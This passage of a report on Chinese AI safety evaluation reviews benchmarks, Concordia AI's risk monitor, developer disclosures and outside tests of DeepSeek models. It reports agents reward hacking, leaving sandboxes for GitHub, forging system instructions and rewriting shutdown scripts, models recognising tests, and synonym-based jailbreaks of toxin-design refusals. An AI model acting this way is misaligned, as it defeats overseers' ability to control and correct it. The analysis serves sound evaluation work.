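Adding the types on agents, social behaviour, biology and chemistry brings the total to 21, or a little over a fifth of the benchmark.

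The catastrophic section makes up a smaller share of the questions. Tong and colleagues count tens of thousands of data points and results, and the robot section alone has 3,403 scenarios. The steps between the published scores suggest that the catastrophic section has about 590 questions. About 180 of these concern over-reliance on AI, while self-replication and power-seeking have only 30 each. A score of 50 per cent on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

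The team got its questions in three ways. For new areas, safety researchers wrote examples by hand, used a language model to produce many more, and screened the results. For some tests of social behaviour, they altered questions from a general knowledge exam. They reused existing test sets for others, including FORTRESS, an American collection that covers weapons of mass destruction.

For most sections, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe, so a lower score is better. GPT-4o was also one of the 22 models tested, so it marked its own answers. To test for behaviour that a model might hide, the researchers compared its answers in a neutral setting with those it gave under pressure. In the sandbagging test, for example, they told the model that the user was on a free plan and should get weaker performance. As in the Shanghai laboratory's version, a model could fail this test just by following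 instructions.

These are some of the results for catastrophic risk, as percentages of unsafe answers. The average covers all seven types:

| Model | Average | Self-replication | Power-seeking | Mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 33 | 13 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 20 | 7 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 | 14 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 37 | 10 | 7 | 91 |
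| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 43 | 87 | 48 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50 | 63 | 43 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 83 | 50 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 100 | 43 | 73 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 68 | 100 | 93 | 52 |

Models did much better on familiar harms. When the researchers asked harmful questions directly, 17 of 18 models gave unsafe answers less than 5 per cent of the time. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had years to train models against these risks and much less time to address newer ones. This is plausible, though the newer tests also use different kinds of question.

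The benchmark is most useful for showing how much a model's safety can vary between types of risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average of all 22 models on catastrophic risk but the worst on robots, where it accepted unsafe instructions 69 per cent of the time. Averages hide such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both averaged 10.5 per cent overall, which Tong and colleagues cite as evidence that open-weight models can be as safe as closed ones. On catastrophic risk, however, Qwen2.5-72B scored 57 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18 per cent.

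### Problems with the ForesightSafety results

ForesightSafety's catastrophic-risk section consists of written scenarios and answers. A model that describes how it would copy itself to another server gets a bad score whether or not it could do so. Fudan's replication experiments, by contrast, required the copy to run. The ForesightSafety results are therefore evidence about what models say they would do or will explain, but very weak evidence about what they can do.

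Tong and colleagues report that risks such as power-seeking grow faster as models become more autonomous, but a fixed-format question-and-answer test cannot show this. In fact, newer models usually scored better than older ones from the same developer. The average for catastrophic risk fell from 61 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 15 per cent with GPT-5.2, and from 52 per cent with Moonshot's Kimi K2 to 27 per cent with Kimi K2.5.

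They also argue that specialised training in reasoning can erode safety, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as their main example. On familiar harms, 12 per cent of its answers were unsafe, compared with 0.3 per cent for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. But it did better on catastrophic risk overall, and it scored 10 per cent for self-replication, compared with 83 per cent for the ordinary model.

The attack tests used five well-known role-play prompts from a public website. They exposed large weaknesses in some models. On familiar harms, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of unsafe answers rose from 4 to 33 per cent. On scientific questions, however, the attacks made Claude Haiku 4.5 look safer, with unsafe answers falling from 25 to 2 per cent. This is probably because Claude's training covered these old prompts, so adding one made the request easier to recognise as an attack. A good score against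 these prompts therefore doesn't show that a model would resist a new attack.

On the scientific questions, all the models tested scored between 23 and 29 per cent without attacks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory found a much wider spread on SOSBench, one of the two sources for these questions. It tested different models, so the comparison is rough, but the narrow range suggests that the choice of questions or the automatic judge affected the scores more than the differences between models did.

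One test of agents is more directly about loss of control than most tests in the catastrophic section. It measures whether a model obeys a human instruction to stop during a long task when it has a strong incentive to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed every time. This is one of the most important results in the benchmark if it holds up, but three such different models could also have failed every time because of how the test presents the interruption. Another team should repeat it with different tasks.

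### Peking University's toxin benchmark

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) at Peking University tested more directly whether models can produce something biologically dangerous. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, they asked 32 models to design proteins that behave like natural toxins. A model can write a protein as a string of letters, one for each building block. A person or language model usually can't tell by reading the string whether it is a plausible toxin or nonsense, so the researchers checked it with biological software.

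SPIKE-Bench is a benchmark of 631 requests based on known toxins, mostly from venomous animals and bacteria. Each answer goes through three stages. The first checks whether the model complied, the second checks whether the sequence resembles a natural protein and would probably fold into a stable shape, and the third predicts whether the protein would be toxic.

The main score, the functional harmfulness rate, is the share of all requests that produce a sequence passing every stage. For example, a model scores 27 per cent if it complies with 80 of 100 requests, 30 of the resulting sequences are plausible, and 27 of those are predicted to be toxic.

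Scores ranged from zero to 50.7 per cent, with a median of 11.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, followed by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at 43.3 per cent. Twenty of the 32 models refused fewer than 5 per cent of the requests.

Across all 32 models, refusals had almost no correlation with the functional score (−0.05). Ten models refused nothing, yet their scores ranged from zero to 24.4 per cent because some could not write a plausible protein. GPT-5.2 refused 42 per cent of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, but both scored about 24 per cent.

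That figure needs careful interpretation, because very high refusal rates did protect models in the standard test. The five models that refused more than 90 per cent of requests all scored 1.1 per cent or less. But this protection could be fragile. GPT-5 refused 97.5 per cent of the original requests, but its functional score rose from 0.3 to 52 per cent when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a set of 50 prompts. Because the sample is small, the likely range is 39 to 65 per cent, but the increase is far too large to be chance.

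Quan and colleagues also trained a small filter to recognise dangerous protein requests before they reach a model. It blocked 98.9 per cent of the benchmark's requests and only 1 per cent of harmless ones. Its detection rate fell to 92 per cent when the requests were disguised as legitimate research. The filter could help a company that hosts a model, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

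All of these results are computer predictions. The team made none of the proteins, to avoid creating confirmed toxins, so a high score does not show that a protein would work or that anyone could produce it or deliver it to a victim. In models that scored at least 1 per cent, the toxicity stage typically classed about 95 per cent of the sequences as toxic, so the score depends mainly on whether the model complied and the protein was plausible. Toxins are also a more limited danger than pathogens that spread from person to person, which the benchmark does not cover.

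### Testing what agents do

Several university benchmarks test agents. Tsinghua's Agent-SafetyBench, from late 2024, places a model in simulated environments, such as an operating system or a database, and checks whether it causes harm while completing a task, for example by performing an operation without permission or using far more resources than it needs. Tong and colleagues ran the test on newer models and found violation rates from 1.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 50 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher rate (28 per cent) than DeepSeek-V3.2 (20 per cent).

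Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have also studied agents using two benchmarks, SafeAgentBench and R-Judge. SafeAgentBench tests how agents respond to hazardous instructions in a simulated home. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell from the record of an agent's actions if anything unsafe happened. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), agents in SafeAgentBench generally failed to reject unsafe plans, even when they understood the task well enough. This suggests that better planning alone will not make an agent cautious.

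A common weakness in this field is using another language model to grade the tests. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists 17 Chinese and foreign agent benchmarks, 14 of which use a model as the evaluator. Model grading is cheap and makes large tests possible, but a judge that reads only the agent's account can miss what happened on the computer.

*LITMUS* (2026) runs 819 high-risk cases in real operating systems and checks both what the agent writes and what changes on the machine. Across the six agents tested, the two often didn't match. *ActBench* (2026) pairs each malicious case with a harmless version of the same task, so that an agent can't get a good score by doing nothing useful. With the same agent software, attacks succeeded between 10.1 and 94.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Chinese evaluators could add both methods to existing tests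 fairly easily.

The failures in these tests are relevant to loss of control, but most are more ordinary. An agent that deletes the wrong database has ignored a limit, but it may have misunderstood its task. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a more worrying pattern across recent Chinese papers. Agents put finishing the task ahead of safety, and some presented improper actions as legitimate. Agents that disguise their actions are harder to supervise, so this part of the research most needs careful follow-up.

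### Do these benchmarks measure refusals instead of ability?

Critics say academic benchmarks mostly count refusals and harmful text, and this is largely true of ForesightSafety Bench. Its catastrophic-risk scores improve when a model declines to answer, and they do not separate a safe model from an incapable one. The agent benchmarks are a partial exception because they record actions, but many still test whether an agent will accept a bad instruction, not whether it could carry out a difficult attack.

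SPIKE-Bench is the best evidence for the criticism and also shows how to respond to it. A test that counted only refusals would have scored ten models the same, though their functional scores differed widely. The functional score still combines willingness with ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero because it refused every request, so its ability to design a toxin is unknown.

Refusal tests are still worth running on hosted models, but Chinese evaluators especially need tests of ability because so many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Fudan's replication studies and PACEbench are better examples for this work because they check whether the model completed the task.

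### What the literature shows about capacity

The academic work shows that researchers outside the Shanghai AI Laboratory can also design and run tests. By 2024 China had at least 11 important AI safety research groups, mostly in universities, although this figure includes groups that work on training methods as well as testing. Public money supports some of the work. Two Beijing city agencies helped fund ForesightSafety Bench, one of them through a project to build a platform for evaluating and defending language models.

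Some groups can also find and fix real security problems. After OpenClaw became popular, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and CAICT disclosed a vulnerability in it and published a repair, according to AI Safety in China. The Beijing institute released a tool for auditing OpenClaw's security, and Tsinghua worked with Ant Group on a framework for protecting it. A repair is stronger evidence of practical skill than another set of test questions, because it can be checked against the vulnerability it is meant to fix.

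The Peking University study is a good sign of care in biology. The team controls access to its requests, has published none of the sequences that passed its tests, and clearly describes the limits of its method. But the study used only public databases and prediction software, and it does not show that Chinese universities could run an uplift trial with human participants or judge classified information about weapons.

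Acceptance at a leading conference shows that expert reviewers considered a study competent and new, but reviewers mainly judge its contribution to research, so an accepted paper may still have only a weak link to catastrophic harm. Quan and colleagues disclose their use of AI under the rules of the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, which suggests that they submitted their paper there but does not show that it was accepted.

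Chinese teams rely heavily on foreign resources. ForesightSafety Bench includes at least six foreign test sets and an American judge, and SPIKE-Bench uses foreign software at each of its three stages. There is little public evidence that foreign teams use Chinese tests, and no clear example of a foreign developer or government institute using one of these university benchmarks to decide whether a model is dangerous. Foreign evaluators may use Chinese tests privately, but a mention in a survey or a public download page doesn't show that they do.

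Joint work by Chinese and foreign researchers is easier to find in policy than in testing. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article on managing extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign researchers. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its contributors included staff from SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk, and Yang Yaodong, one of the senior researchers behind SPIKE-Bench.

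These contacts could help researchers arrange a shared experiment, but the conference report was not one. Its writing group came entirely from organisations in China, and foreign contributors supplied content or comments. ForesightSafety Bench and SPIKE-Bench also list only Chinese affiliations. On this evidence, Chinese academics have working relationships with foreign experts but less of a public record of building and running dangerous-capability tests with them.

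## What do Concordia AI's risk monitoring reports measure?

Concordia AI's monitoring reports measure how models score on existing tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and on tests of whether they refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, combines these results into a risk index. At launch it covered cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes the platform as China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier risks.

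Concordia built the platform because developers assess their own models in different ways and without independent checks, while outside tests are usually run only once. ForesightSafety Bench, for example, compared 22 models at one point in time. Regular monitoring can show whether the whole industry is getting safer, provided the tests stay comparable between editions.

### From test results to a risk index

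The Capability Score reflects how well a model does on test tasks such as exploiting a software flaw or finding a mistake in a laboratory procedure. The Safety Score reflects results such as how often a model refuses harmful questions, so a higher score is better. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is high when a model is capable and poorly protected.

An invented formula shows how such an index behaves, although Concordia's own calculation may differ:

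Risk Index = Capability Score × (1 − *w* × Safety Score ÷ 100)

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much credit a model gets for its safeguards. These are the results for two imaginary models:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index if *w* = 1 | Index if *w* = 0.4 | Index if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 8 | 51 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 30 | 48 | 60 |

With full credit for safeguards, model A's index is 80 × (1 − 0.9) = 8, and model B's is 60 × (1 − 0.5) = 30. Model A is more capable but has the lower index because it refuses far more. Similarly, in Concordia's first report, GPT-5 had the best score on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, yet OpenAI's GPT models kept a low index in all four areas.

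Model A becomes the riskier of the two once the weight *w* falls below about 0.48. No single value of *w* is correct, because the credit a model should get for its safeguards depends on how easily an attacker could get past them. A high weight might be reasonable for a well-monitored hosted service, but for an open-weight model, whose users can remove its refusals, a cautious evaluator would choose a weight close to zero and look mainly at capability.

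Refusals can lower a model's Capability Score as well as raise its Safety Score, so the index may count them in the model's favor twice. Concordia checked for refusals of capability tasks when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, and the same check would be valuable in the monitor.

Concordia also compares models without choosing how to weight capability against safety. It identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Models A and B are on this frontier, but a model C that scores 50 for capability and 70 for safety is not, because model B is more capable and less safe.

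Most of the models on the frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Concordia found that these models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, which is worrying. Their prevalence on the frontier adds little to that concern, because the most capable model is always on the frontier, regardless of its safeguards. Models with much higher capability scores would therefore tend to fill the frontier even if they were no less safe than the others.

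### Record indices in 2025

Concordia's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest index recorded so far had risen by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control.

These figures track a running maximum, which can't go down. If three models come out in turn with indices of 20, 30 and 12, the running maximum goes from 20 to 30 and stays there. The records therefore show that at least one model was riskier by this measure than any before it, but the typical model may not have become riskier.

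Readers also can't use the percentages to rank the four areas by danger. A rise from 10 to 15 points is an increase of 50 per cent, while a larger rise, from 40 to 47 points, is only 17.5 per cent. Each area has its own tests, so the points may not be comparable across areas either.

Risk scores varied much more between developers than the headline figures suggest. The GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, then declined. xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. A developer with a poor result could evidently improve within a year, and repeated testing lets regulators and customers see changes that a single round would miss.

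The scores on separate tests are easier to interpret than the index. These were the main capability results:

| Test | What it measures | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | Best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | Best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag tasks | Best score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
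| BioLP-Bench | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| Cloning Scenarios | Solving problems in copying and joining DNA | Two models beat human experts |
| SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model scored 71.5, against 79 for humans |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly, with little difference between models |

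The CyBench result is especially notable because the Shanghai AI Laboratory had proposed a yellow line at 40 per cent. The best model in the laboratory's own tests, which covered models available by July 2025, scored only 25 per cent. The two organisations may have given models different tools or numbers of attempts, so the result doesn't prove that a model had crossed the laboratory's line. But the increase is equivalent to solving 16 of the full set of 40 tasks instead of 10, and it should have prompted a closer look at the best models.

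In biology, both organisations found that OpenAI's o4-mini beat the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so the result is less likely to come from a simple mistake in running the test. On the cloning questions, no model in the laboratory's July 2025 tests had come close to the experts. Two models beat them in Concordia's report, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was newer than any model the laboratory had tested by then. These results suggest that models could help with some specialist problems, but neither organisation measured whether using a model improved people's practical laboratory work.

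### Weak refusals

Concordia's safeguard results show that many developers had done little to prevent misuse in biology. Concordia tested models on harmful questions from two benchmarks, SciKnowEval and SOSBench. On SciKnowEval, 40 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful questions, and 35 per cent refused fewer than half. On the biological part of SOSBench, 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, and 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent.

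Models did only somewhat better on chemistry. On the chemical part of SOSBench, 30 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of harmful questions, and a quarter refused fewer than 40 per cent. Refusal rates had hardly improved over the year.

Concordia also ran StrongReject, which tests models against 31 methods of getting past their safety training. Forty per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100, and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80. Testing many forms of attack gives better evidence about safeguards than asking harmful questions directly, though no fixed set covers every attack.

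Concordia found that open-weight and proprietary models generally had similar capability and safety scores, although the best models were mostly proprietary. Open-weight models scored notably lower only in biology. Similar scores do not mean similar danger once a model's weights are public. In its DeepSeek assessment, Concordia made the related point that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily carry less risk in deployment.

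### What changed in 2026

Concordia AI announced its next report, covering the first quarter of 2026, in *AI Safety in China* on 29 May. The trends had begun to diverge, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety in loss of control had stagnated.

The first half of that finding is a real change from 2025, when refusals were weak and chemistry had barely improved. The second half fits the gap ForesightSafety Bench found between familiar harms and newer risks. The improvement in safeguards calls for some caution, because a developer could have raised its model's refusal score by training it on questions very like those in the public tests.

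Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The reported rise is much larger than the increases of 17 to 50 per cent in 2025, but the two sets of figures can be compared only if the tests and the scale stayed the same.

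The best scores on the three cyber tests in 2025 average about 73 out of 100, so even perfect scores would raise that average by only 37 per cent. A severalfold rise in a cyber index would need something else, such as much weaker safeguards, harder tests with more room for improvement, or a new way of calculating the index. Concordia had just reported that misuse safeguards were improving, so a change in the tests or the calculation is probably part of the explanation.

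Running both versions on the same few models would show how much of the increase comes from the change in method. If an unchanged model has an index of 20 under the old method and 60 under the new one, the new method accounts for the whole threefold rise. Any further increase for newer models would be evidence of growing risk.

A threshold could make the reports more practical, since developers can act more easily on a crossed threshold than on a rise in an index. Its usefulness depends on why Concordia chose that level and whether it did so before seeing the results.

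### Problems with public benchmarks

Public tests let others repeat Concordia's work, but they become less informative as models improve. The best model scored 91.7 on CyberSecEval2 in 2025, which left little room to distinguish it from a much stronger successor. Scores may therefore stay flat even while capabilities improve rapidly. Adding harder tests solves this problem, but evaluators then can't compare new models with older ones unless they rerun the older models on the new tests.

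Contamination, by contrast, makes models look more capable than they are. The risk is greatest for quizzes such as WMDP, where remembering an answer is enough. It is smaller for a capture-the-flag task that requires the model to break into a running computer, although published solutions can still help.

The American company Gray Swan tries to avoid this by writing its own tests and keeping the questions private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in November 2026, and it draws its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. It gives results in units that readers can understand, such as the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. However, outsiders can't check whether private questions are fair or marked correctly. Concordia could add a small private set to its public tests and watch for models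 that do much better on the public questions.

Most of the named tests come from Western groups. Stanford University researchers led CyBench and Meta produced CyberSecEval2, although SciKnowEval comes from Zhejiang University in China. Using shared tests makes it easier for foreign evaluators to compare Concordia's figures with their own. The tests are less informative about how Chinese models respond to their main users, since a model may refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in Chinese. Running translated versions of the refusal tests would be an easy way to check this.

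Even a fresh, well-translated test measures only part of the risk. Bengio and colleagues, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. A low index in Concordia's monitor therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, and a high one is a reason to run more realistic tests, such as an uplift study.

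### Honesty as a substitute for loss of control

The loss-of-control results depend partly on MASK, the honesty benchmark that the Shanghai laboratory also used. In Concordia's 2025 report, only four models scored above 80, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Concordia calls honesty an important proxy and an early warning for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities, actions or intentions.

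This is a sensible reason to monitor honesty, since people who supervise an AI agent often rely on its own account of its work. But honesty and loss-of-control risk are only loosely related. An agent that copied itself to another server and openly reported it would be honest but still a serious problem, while a model with a poor honesty score may be unable to escape human control. The 50 per cent rise in the loss-of-control index is therefore harder to interpret than the cyber results, which include attacks that either worked or failed.

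Adding tests that record models' actions would make the monitor's loss-of-control scores a more direct measure of the danger. Gray Swan, for instance, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Concordia AI has shown that it can run tests of this kind too, because its DeepSeek assessment covered self-replication and resistance to shutdown. It found that the model often recognised typical shutdown tests as tests, and it advised caution in interpreting the results. This evaluation awareness could still make the monitor's scores unreliable if such tests were added.

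### Independence from the companies it monitors

Tse and colleagues describe Concordia as independent, but it has now done paid work for at least one company on the platform, DeepSeek, which commissioned the 2026 assessment. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms are good protections for that assessment, but an organisation hoping for more commissions could still be gentler in its regular monitoring.

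Because the reports use public tests, another team can run the same questions on the same models and see whether the scores match. To check the index as well, outsiders need the weights, the prompts and the settings for each model. Independently repeating even one quarterly report would be a strong test of both Concordia's accuracy and its impartiality.

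## What do Chinese developers publish, and what do outside testers find?

Chinese developers have published safety results for only a small share of their models. In late 2026, two Chinese evaluators supplied some of the missing information by testing DeepSeek models and publishing the results. Both reported that DeepSeek had made its models safer, but that the models still sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down.

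### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6 per cent). The result was available at or before launch for only nine releases (1.1 per cent of the total).

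SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model. The result could come from a test of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safety training). For example, "our model refused 94 per cent of 500 harmful requests" would count, but "we tested our model thoroughly for safety" would not (both statements are invented). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

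The rule counts a toxicity score as much as a test on biological weapons, so the number of releases with published results on catastrophic risks is probably well below 31. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the percentages are.

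The percentages may also make the leading models look less tested than they are. Every release counts equally, so if a company offers a model in eight sizes and publishes results only for the largest, it scores one out of eight. The count also includes models from 2021, when hardly any developers tested for dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but a fair comparison would apply the same counting rule to both countries' flagship models.

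A more serious problem is that 22 of the 31 results came out after launch, when the developer of an open-weight model could no longer withdraw it.

### Why silence does not mean a developer ran no tests

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Its system card, the document that describes a model and its testing, mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for this but acknowledged that it might have run tests and kept the results private. Publishing results may embarrass a developer or show attackers where its model is weak, and no binding Chinese rule requires developers to publish tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies that file a security assessment with the internet regulator have also done some content testing that the public may never see.

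The SemiAnalysis count therefore measures transparency but is a poor measure of technical capacity. It is still a fair basis for criticism, because regulators abroad, customers and other researchers can't check or learn from private tests.

Disclosure is also weak at some American companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in the same tier as the American companies xAI and Meta, well below the top three developers. Companies in this tier had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, although several had begun to improve. One of the top three had run no uplift trial with human participants in its latest round of assessments.

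### What developers admit about their agents

Developers reveal more about misbehaviour in technical papers on how they trained their models. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 and found that all the laboratories were struggling with reward hacking. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that developers can't simply patch this problem, because training a model hard towards an imperfect goal inevitably causes it.

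Some of the incidents went beyond cheating on a test:

- **Moonshot** reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training, as more capable agents explored more aggressively.
- **Xiaomi, Z.AI and DeepSeek** reported that agents used the network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test, including on the code-sharing site GitHub.
- **DeepSeek** added that its model reached GitHub by other routes when it had no permission to go there. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

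In late September, an Alibaba team compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The team did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the result is little evidence of the models' ability to escape.

These admissions are also evidence of the developers' technical skill, because discovering that an agent has forged an instruction requires detailed logs of its actions and someone to examine them. DeepSeek evidently had both, though it had published little about safety testing.

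Colville found no paper in which a Chinese developer reported that its model had escaped a properly configured sandbox or caused a security incident in someone else's systems. This is only weak reassurance, because developers choose what to report. MiniMax wrote openly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but said nothing about sandbox escapes. Moonshot described how it struggled to control Kimi K3 but didn't mention that the model tended to look for answers outside its sandbox. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested the model in August, in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to selected websites, it went straight to GitHub. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 also broke out of a UK AISI test environment.

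One of the fullest accounts of an incident concerns Tencent, which disclosed in October that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that, according to researchers, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible. It found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls on agents' internet access. The episode shows that evaluators need secure test environments as much as developers do.

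Chinese regulations from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to tell the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. Z.AI at first kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said they were all already public. It later removed the list and said future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville reasonably concludes that technical papers are valuable but cannot replace a reliable system for reporting incidents.

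### Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 26 November 2026, Concordia AI published the most thorough outside assessment of a Chinese model so far. DeepSeek commissioned the work, which covered DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, a version from August. Concordia tested the model for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

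Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. The main misuse concerns were cyberattacks and biology.

In cyber offence, the model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. A model can be useful to criminals without that ability. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Tests that measure only whether a model can complete an attack alone would miss this kind of help.

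In biology, V4 Pro beat human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia concluded that the model might help people troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. It also showed extensive knowledge of chemistry but trailed the strongest other models in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.

V4 Pro was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

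Concordia found that the model had a limited ability to replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods. But to avoid being switched off, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them.

### How much the guardrails help

V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through a guarded interface. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models Concordia tested. A model may therefore be much less safe when someone downloads it and runs it without guardrails than when customers use it through a well-protected service.

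Concordia also used adaptive jailbreak attacks, in which the attacker changes approach based on how the model responds. These are harder to resist than a fixed list of prompts because the developer can't train the model on the exact attacks in advance. The adaptive attacks reduced V4 Pro's safety performance by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area.

Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the imaginary model had fallen to 25, the smallest gain would raise it to about 43 and the largest to about 72, which is still below its starting point. The guardrails help, but a persistent attacker could still get past them some of the time.

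Concordia checked the reliability of its scores more carefully than many evaluators do. It looked for test questions in the model's training data and read the logs for signs that the model had refused a capability task, recognised a test or found an unintended shortcut. V4 Pro showed some tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though few exact shortcuts were available. DeepSeek had described similar behaviour in its technical work, which makes both accounts more credible.

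The logs also showed that V4 Pro often recognised well-known tests, including one called Shutdown-Resistance. The 40 per cent rate could therefore overstate the rate in normal use, if the model treated the test as a puzzle, or understate it, if the model behaved better under test. Fudan researchers also found evaluation awareness in many leading models, including ones from Z.AI and Meta, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*.

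### Fangcun AI on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI had published its assessment of another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, a month earlier. The assessment's 34 tests examined whether an agent built on the model would go beyond a user's instructions, evade human oversight or influence people improperly. The tests mostly measured propensity, so they provide little evidence about whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

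The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. In some areas it approached or matched leading closed models, according to the Global Times. But The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, when warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The rate fell to 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

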